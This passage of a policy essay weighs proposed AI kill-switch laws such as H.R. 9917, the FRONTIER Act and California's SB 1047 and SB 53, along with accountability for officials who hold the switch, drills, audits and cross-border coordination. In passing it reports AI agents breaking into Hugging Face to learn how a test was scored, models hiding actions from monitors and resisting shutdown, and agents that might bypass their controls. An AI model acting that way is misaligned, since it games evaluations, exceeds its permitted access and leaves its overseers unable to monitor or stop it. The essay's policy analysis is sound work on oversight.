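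A judge could suspend the order quickly under the court's ordinary powers, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no standard for how much evidence the secretary needs. It also sends the case to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September 2026, rather than to a trial court. A trial court in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. If most frontier models sometimes hide things from monitors, a secretary could find a covered incident at almost any company and choose which one to act against.

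Even so, the founder would be better off than Anthropic was in June, when Commerce did not have to show that anything had happened, explain its reasons or answer an appeal within a week. But H.R. 9917 would leave the export powers in place, so a secretary who expected to lose in court under the new law could ask a colleague at Commerce to write a letter under those powers instead.

### Other designs

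The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The companies, not the government, would be responsible for using it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senators never voted on the bill's merits, although headlines said that the Senate had blocked it.

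Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Paul's worry about small medical tools applies less to H.R. 9917, because the bill's financial tests would exclude nearly all of them. But a large hospital system that runs on a frontier model could still lose access to the model if the secretary ordered the developer to shut it down.

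Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day as Lieu's bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. WLRN reports that the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". In this respect it goes further than either of the other two bills, because the secretary could act before an incident and against a model still in training. The bill would also license independent organisations to assess AI companies, which might give the secretary better evidence than a phone call from a rival company. But courts would find it harder to test an official's prediction of a catastrophe than an event that has already happened, so the wider power is also easier to abuse.

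Two years earlier, in August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The duty covered training runs, models and modified versions under the developer's control, so it left out copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million test in H.R. 9917.

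Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured openness about safety practices, independent assessment and incident reporting. The law that followed, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and normally to report critical incidents within 15 days. It does not require them to keep an off-switch, and though it helps California learn about some dangerous systems, it gives the state no power to stop them.

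| Proposal | Who decides to stop | Trigger | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident that has occurred | Large models that a company offers to others |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | A company's AI development |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's judgement | Advanced models sold in the United States |
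| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Training, models and modified versions it controls |

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers shutting down data centres and provides for drills and High Court challenges. Because the power would apply to buildings, it could stop the gang's modified model if the rented machines were in Britain, whoever had developed the model. It could also shut down a bank's systems in the same building, and it would not reach machines abroad. The drills are the part most worth copying, because an engineer who has rehearsed a shutdown knows whether the generators will start and which carrier is missing from the list. An American company could comply with H.R. 9917 for years without testing its switch.

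### Are the triggers too vague?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, Lawfare, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would use it, because it names the official who gives the order and requires the company to carry it out. The bill is much less clear about when a shutdown would be justified, because it uses words such as "intention" and "goal", which are hard to apply even to people. As the dispute over Palisade's experiments showed, engineers disagree about whether a model that resists shutdown has a goal or has merely misread its instructions.

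The bill's supporters care more about having some power before a crisis. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praises the sponsors for "confronting this before a crisis forces the question". Another argument for broad wording is that it can cover incidents legislators didn't predict. Few would have predicted that agents would break into another company to learn how a test was scored. The secretary would have to make yearly rules on who is covered, which shutdown abilities companies must keep and when they must report incidents. But the bill does not direct the secretary to clarify what counts as an incident, so courts might have to do so during an emergency.

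### Misuse and minimum compliance

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve cyber intrusions. This is a prediction with no record of the power's use to check it against, but the case of the vengeful secretary makes it believable. Supporters can partly answer him by pointing to the appeal, the court review and the report to Congress. Kennedy would leave the decision with companies, which removes the secretary's temptation to misuse the power, but a developer might then wait too long because stopping costs it money.

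Thierer also expects companies to build only the legal minimum the department asks for, "as opposed to competing on safety". This can happen, particularly when inspectors check paperwork rather than performance. His alternative depends on companies competing on safety, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly because its rivals were not pausing. A legal minimum raises the standard for companies that do nothing, while doing little harm to those that already do more.

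Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers the economic argument against it by saying that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will "ship faster" and win customers their competitors can't. If so, they have a good reason to build the controls without a law. The stronger case for a mandate is that much of the harm from a runaway agent falls on third parties such as Hugging Face, which are not the developer's customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

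Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. According to the office, the question was whether developers should have the capability, which is much less contentious than letting a cabinet member order its use. The poll is therefore little evidence of how voters view the part of the bill that critics fear most.

### A target for attackers, and a loss for defenders

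A saboteur could steal access to a mandatory off-switch and use it to shut down AI models. For hosted models, this adds less risk than it might seem, because their developers can already halt them within minutes, and an attacker with the right passwords could do so today. H.R. 9917 also creates no central control that could stop every company's models at once. A forged order is a more practical danger. The bill requires companies to act as soon as practicable but does not specify how they should verify an order, so an anxious engineer might obey a convincing fake. The department could reduce that risk at little expense by agreeing on a verification method with each company in advance.

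*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and is attacking the grid. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, lists the piece as an affiliate's work. A shutdown could make such an attack worse, for example, by disabling the defenders' AI. If the attacking agent and a power company's security team used the same hosted model, a full stop would disable both, but the attacker might have a second copy running elsewhere.

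Hugging Face's staff experienced a limited version of this in July, when commercial models refused to help them analyse the break-in. The bill offers some protection through backups, earlier versions and the suspension of individual accounts. If officials knew which account the attacker was using, they could suspend it and leave the defenders connected. If they didn't, they would have to choose between cutting off the attacker and keeping the defenders connected, and the bill does not require them to consider the defenders when issuing the order.

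### Can a law stop a copy?

TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control". That is true for the gang with the open-weight model, but the June withdrawal showed that it is not true for a frontier model that exists only on its developer's servers. The German broadcaster DW warns that models may one day become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. A law could still help with such a model if officials used it early, but H.R. 9917 lets them act only after the model has hidden something, resisted or gone astray.

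Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring to a shutdown power. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", Giella reports. The July agents had already grabbed computers autonomously at Hugging Face, but the two companies could still shut them out. Monitoring fits that case well, because OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but lacked information.

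Monitoring and shutdown powers can coexist, and some bills would provide for monitoring. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Mike Lawler (R-NY) and Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ), would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access. A water company that could tell whose agent was on its network would know whom to contact. The guidelines would not make criminals register their agents, so if the company found an unregistered agent, it would know only that it should cut the connection.

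## Keeping whoever holds the switch accountable

The bills in Congress specify what happens to a company that disobeys a stop order, but not to an official who issues a bad one. Accountability means that whoever uses an off-switch has to give reasons, that somebody else can review the decision, and that whoever makes a bad decision faces consequences. A South Korean appeals court sentenced the former interior minister to nine years in prison after he relayed an order to cut power and water to news organisations. An American president who gave such an order would be harder to punish, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts. American safeguards therefore have to work mostly before an order takes effect or very soon after.

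### Always and never

An off-switch has to work whenever it is needed and stay unused the rest of the time. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls it the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks defines it, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders them to, and never without a legal order.

Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a Senate committee that solving one half of the dilemma can make the other half worse. If a president lets field commanders launch on their own authority, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer might start a war. Locks that disable a warhead until somebody enters a code prevent a thief from using it, but they also prevent a military unit from firing if it never receives the code.

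The two-person rule serves the "never" side by guarding against unauthorized use. When a launch order reaches a Minuteman missile crew, two officers compare its code with one sealed in a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. An AI developer could similarly split its shutdown credentials between two engineers. That would stop a lone saboteur, but it would also delay a needed shutdown if one engineer missed the call.

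Feaver ranks people first, then rules, then equipment. He describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways round them, often without their superiors' knowledge. If engineers had to wait an hour for a second approval every time they restarted a faulty server, they might start sharing passwords, which would let one person bypass the two-person rule.

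He thinks the best reforms give leaders more time to decide. Cutting an AI agent's network connection while leaving it running may give them that time. Adam Thierer fears that officials would misuse a kill switch, which concerns the "never" half of the dilemma. He also doubts the "always" half, and told Reason that officials were very unlikely to be able to use a kill switch immediately against an intrusion.

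### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The two-person rule guards against a rogue launch crew but not against a bad decision by the president. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to another article in War on the Rocks, the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president has given an order. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training for missile duty, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

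One of the main dangers with AI is that a lawful holder of the switch will misuse it, and copying the missile crew's procedure would do little to prevent that. Two engineers at Anthropic could have confirmed that the Commerce Secretary's letter of June 2026 was genuine without learning whether it was justified.

Another difference, which makes the AI problem easier, is that officials can usually switch a model back on, whereas nobody can recall a missile that has landed. Switching the model back on doesn't help a patient who died in the meantime, but it is still reasonable to let officials stop an AI system first and face review afterwards, which would be absurd for a nuclear strike. Governments can also publish most of the shutdown procedure, whereas much of nuclear command is secret.

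But governments keep warheads in their own custody, while AI models run mostly on private machines. An AI agent, unlike a warhead, might also try to bypass its own controls. Perez argues that the equipment that verifies and enforces a stop order should work independently of the agent. The agent should not be able to judge whether a valid order binds it.

### Three holders

Suppose three people hold the off-switch and decide independently. Each has a 5% chance of backing a wrongful stop and a 10% chance of failing to back a necessary one. The chance that the group makes either mistake depends on how many of them have to agree.

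| Rule | Chance that a wrongful stop goes ahead | Chance that a needed stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, no colleagues | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three can order it | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Suppose each of three holders, acting independently, has a 5% chance of backing a wrongful stop and a 10% chance of failing to back a needed one. If any one holder can act alone, the chance of a wrongful stop is 14.3% (1 - 0.95^3) and the chance that a needed stop fails is 0.1% (0.1^3). If two must agree, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to about 0.7% (3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3), but the chance that a needed stop fails rises to 2.8% (3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3).

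Requiring two of three holders to agree makes both wrongful and failed stops less likely than relying on a single holder, but it isn't always the best rule. Compared with letting any one of the three act, it cuts the chance of a wrongful stop by about 13.5 percentage points and raises the chance of a failed one by 2.7. If situations that call for a stop and those that don't arise equally often, letting any one holder act is better when a failed stop does more than about five times as much damage as a wrongful one.

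A law could let any one holder of the switch order a pause of a few hours and require a second holder's approval to extend it. But a few hours can be enough for someone plotting to seize power. A short communications cutoff might have been enough in Seoul on the night martial law was declared.

### Holders who answer to one president

These figures assume that each holder decides independently. Suppose instead that one president appoints all three, can dismiss them, and wants an opponent's AI shut down. If each has an 80% chance of complying to keep the job, at least two will comply about 90% of the time. Even if the law requires all three to agree, the wrongful shutdown would still go ahead about half the time. The president could also tell all three to leave a friendly company's dangerous model running.

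Giving the switch to the heads of independent agencies no longer solves this problem in the United States. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to fire the heads of most such agencies at will. The president can also fire the officials whom H.R. 9917 would require the Homeland Security Secretary to consult.

Holders are more independent if different people can appoint and remove them. One might be a minister, another a judge and another somebody chosen by the legislature. The last is difficult in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. A judge is a more practical second holder, since judges already approve search warrants. Even then, an honest minister and judge who both rely on the same misleading report from a developer will probably make the same mistake.

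### Triggers and evidence

If a law states in advance what justifies a stop, a minister will find it harder to invent a reason later. Industrial plants already work this way. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. The triggers, such as a pressure limit, are set beforehand, so staff don't have to debate them during an emergency.

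An agent's conduct is harder to measure than pressure, and an attacker could use a published threshold to stay just below it. Perez found only two risk triggers that don't depend on the company's own judgement, one in South Korean law and one in Vietnamese law. The EU's AI Act requires a hospital to look for risks that remain even when it follows the supplier's instructions, but gives it no independent means of finding them.

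The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for test questions about hacking or weapons, but it is harder to justify for the rules on when a company must act.

Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give technical and security agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Kornbluh also wants default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, like those Congress set for hazardous waste. These rules would keep an agency from blocking the law by doing nothing, but legislators would have to write them before they knew much about the technology.

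Whoever applies the triggers needs evidence that the developer hasn't selected. Perez would give a hospital access to the supplier's test records and have it report serious incidents to the supplier and the authority at the same time. European law currently requires it to inform the supplier first. If the hospital had credible evidence of danger, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision within a set period. Officials would then also have to explain any decision to leave a dangerous system running.

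Outside evaluators can look deeper than customers. Dario Amodei has proposed placing them inside AI companies with employee-level access and a right to publish. Perez wants the law to guarantee such access, along with a right to challenge the company's findings and get an answer from the authority. The EU's panel of independent scientists can already warn that a general-purpose model poses a risk, but it cannot make a company open the model to inspection unless the European Commission intervenes.

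The main weakness of private auditing is that the audited company usually pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before it collapsed in 2001, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would have the government assign the testers. That would keep companies from picking lenient testers, though an administration could assign hostile ones.

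Public evaluators also need money. Kornbluh puts the federal AI testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The comparison is rough, because there are far more drugs than frontier models. Still, METR's narrow investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits. The centre's whole budget would cover the computing for about 25 such inquiries and leave nothing for staff.

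### Judges, expiry dates and legislators

Perez proposes a new emergency power over the companies that supply computing, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. An agency could order them to interrupt specified activity when serious harm was imminent. For each order, the agency would have to give its reasons and limit disruption to other users. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review.

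American surveillance law offers a precedent for acting first and asking a judge soon afterwards. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI could cancel a stop order automatically unless a judge confirmed it within, say, 48 hours. But the surveillance court normally hears only the government's side and has approved nearly all applications. Court review of a stop order would be a stronger check if the company and the hospitals could take part, and if the law specified how much evidence the government needed. Judges may still defer to claims about national security that they can't test in two days.

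Expiry dates also work badly if the person who issued the order can renew it without anyone's approval. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Presidents have continued the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Requiring a judge or the legislature to approve each renewal would make renewal less automatic. It would not prevent a short, well-timed stop, since a seven-day order issued five days before an election would last past the voting without needing renewal.

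Legislators can question officials in public and change the law, but they need information to do so. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends troops into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. Presidents have filed many such reports, but Congress has rarely forced a withdrawal. A report on an AI shutdown could likewise have little effect if the president's party controlled the legislature.

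The executive can also make it risky for companies to talk to legislators. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, according to a client alert listed beside Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*. The order's title refers to protecting the executive's privileges. If a committee asked a developer with federal contracts whether an official had pressed it to cut off a critic, the developer would have to tell the White House before it answered the committee.

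### Records, drills and restarts

A reviewer can judge a stop order only if records of it survive. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Anyone who changes an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. If a court and a parliamentary office each kept copies of the fingerprints, a ministry could not rewrite the log undetected. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch improperly issued security certificates.

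Such a log exposes later changes, but it can't show whether an entry was true when it was written or whether any entries were left out. A minister who phones a company to demand a shutdown may leave no entry. Perez would also keep essential records where the agent cannot reach them, with offline copies that staff regularly test. The need to preserve records also affects the order in which engineers act, because cutting the power to a machine can corrupt the logs they need.

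Drills show whether a shutdown plan works in practice. North America's grid reliability organisation has run a large exercise every two years since 2011 in which utilities practise responding to attacks. For AI, Perez would require a plan to be in place before a system is deployed, binding every company whose cooperation is needed to stop it. According to Kornbluh, an expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes making developers prove that their shutdown mechanism works.

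A drill that everyone expects on a quiet afternoon is easier than an emergency, and an agent might behave differently in a test. Feaver says that reviews of nuclear command found faults in procedures and people more often than in equipment, so a useful drill would include the phone calls and approvals as well as the switch. An official could also pass off a real cutoff as a drill, but this would be harder if a court had to be given the date and length of each drill in advance.

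After a stop, whoever holds the switch has to decide when the system can run again. Perez wants each stop order to state the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the company has met them. The Federal Aviation Administration has done this for a single product, the Boeing 737 MAX. It grounded the plane in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, after publishing the software and pilot training changes it required.

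Testing a repaired flight-control system is easier than showing that a model will never again hide its actions. A certifier who fears blame might refuse to sign, and a temporary stop could become permanent. A fixed deadline for the decision would reduce that risk, but the certifier might still refuse when the deadline arrived.

### Who pays, and who can speak up

A wrongful stop costs customers money, but the official who ordered it usually loses nothing. Compensating customers would attach a financial cost to the decision. Such payments can also encourage early warning. During bird flu outbreaks, the US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for live birds that it orders destroyed, but not for birds that the virus has already killed, so a farmer who reports an infection early loses less.

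A similar scheme could reimburse hospitals for moving to another system when a court found a stop unjustified. Paying users rather than developers would avoid rewarding a company for building a dangerous model. However, the money would come from taxpayers, not the minister, and the prospect of a large bill might discourage a needed stop. Payment also could not make up for a death, or for an election held while the opposition's systems were off.

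Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be legally required to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. This would reduce the damage to be compensated, but the institutions would have to pay for the preparation even if no shutdown ever happened.

Employees are often the first to know when a company ignores a danger or an official applies improper pressure. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and report on it to their directors and officers every quarter. New York's RAISE Act contains no such rule. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

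These American laws are better suited to exposing a dangerous model than an abusive stop. If an official told an engineer to cut off a critic's account, the engineer might struggle to describe this as a catastrophic risk. Government employees who saw the order being prepared would have to rely on other laws, and Hering's career shows the risk of questioning the chain of command. Protecting employees who report misuse of the switch would fill this gap, provided that they could go to a court or legislator and not only to their superiors.

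### Promises and statutes

Many existing measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

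The accord that Trump called "morally binding" has no legal force, carries no penalties and names no supervising agency, according to *Trump's AI Accord* in the National Law Review. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Perez adds that the accord contains nothing about halting an AI system.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A company can hardly break this commitment, because it only expresses an opinion. The signatories use the firmer word "will" only when they agree to meet regularly and develop standards.

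The accord may still be useful as a first draft of legislation. It suggests that legislators might eventually turn its measures into law, and six large companies would find it awkward to oppose outside audits they have publicly endorsed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new federal Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counting from the force's announcement on 4 October, the deadline is about the start of February 2027.

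*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, and concludes that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain motivated actors. It argues for binding vetoes with automatic penalties. Automatic penalties leave less room for favouritism but make mistaken accusations harder to correct. The paper acknowledges that even its three binding examples have had only partial success.

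| Measure | Legal status | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal and outside audits | No penalties and no stop provision |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, governed by contract | Employee-level access and a right to publish | No regulator can enforce it |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Incident reports, whistleblower protection | No power to stop a model |
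| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | No power to stop a model |
| Connecticut's verification pilot | In law from July 2027, voluntary to join | Up to five approved verifiers | State enforcers cannot use the results |

The binding laws in California and New York mainly require companies to give information to officials. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should then do. Both exempt the reports from public-records laws and provide only for yearly public summaries, so voters would struggle to learn whether officials had ignored a warning.

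Connecticut's pilot, which runs until 2030, comes closest to an audit law among the state measures that Perez describes. Approved organisations will check whether models meet standards for reducing risk. Their findings can serve as evidence only in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage. That limit may persuade companies to volunteer, but those that most need an audit can stay out.

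California may go further. *What is a kill switch* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider, among other things, a kill switch for advanced AI. The resulting plan, as Kornbluh describes it, would have state-licensed auditors monitor the largest developers continuously and let the state order a dangerous model shut down. A governor would then have a switch the president did not control. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether any of this becomes law.

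### When another country holds the switch

Even a country with good courts can depend on a switch outside their jurisdiction. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the American order of June 2026 cut Britain off from two Anthropic models without warning. British ministers had no part in the decision, and British voters could not remove anyone who made it. Britain's own export powers are mainly meant to stop risky technology from leaving the country, so they would not have restored access.

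*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for its own kill switch. One objection, given in the headline, is that American systems would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British switch could not halt a model running in Virginia, but it could stop agents on British machines and block a foreign model's access to a British hospital. It would not have helped with Britain's problem in June, which was keeping a service on.

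In the early 1960s, launching the American Thor missiles at British bases required a key from an officer of each country, so either government could prevent a launch. An ally that relies on American AI similarly needs a say before the United States withdraws the service. The two governments could agree to require notice, written reasons and extra time for hospitals and utilities. An American president who believed that a model was about to cause a disaster would probably ignore the notice period, but would still have to explain why.

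A domestic alternative protects an ally better than a promise does. A country could build its own frontier model at great expense, or run an open-weight model on servers at home. No foreign government could withdraw the weights already on those servers, though new versions and replacement chips might still come from abroad. The model might also perform worse than the best American ones, and the country would need to be able to stop it without the developer's help. A hospital may be better off keeping such a model as a tested backup than using it every day.

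The availability of substitute models also limits what any country can stop alone. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the program that turns a model into an agent can be as short as 20 to 30 lines. If it loses access to one company's model, it can switch to another's, including a Chinese one. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. A guarantee is a very demanding standard, and an attack might end without a shutdown, because officials could also cancel the agent's accounts, and the replacement model might not be good enough to continue the attack. But if an American order only caused the agent to move to a Chinese server, the United States would need China's help to stop it.

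Voluntary cooperation across borders can work, within limits. Security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a coalition against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A voluntary effort to stop a rogue agent could similarly fall short if a company refused to block it.

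The United States and China have begun to set up a way to talk during an AI incident. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the American side also announced a channel for incidents. If agents from a Chinese company's test broke into an American grid operator, Beijing could promptly tell Washington that the attack was not a military operation and which accounts to block. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had announced it. A similar delay would be much more dangerous between two nuclear powers.

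The channel helps only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments may also not report an incident because doing so would reveal a weakness or a secret system. The channel gives neither country the power to order a stop in the other, and an agreement to share that power looks unlikely for now. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Under a narrower agreement, the two countries could exchange the network addresses and stolen credentials that an agent was using. Each could then block the agent on its own territory without giving the other access to its off-switch.
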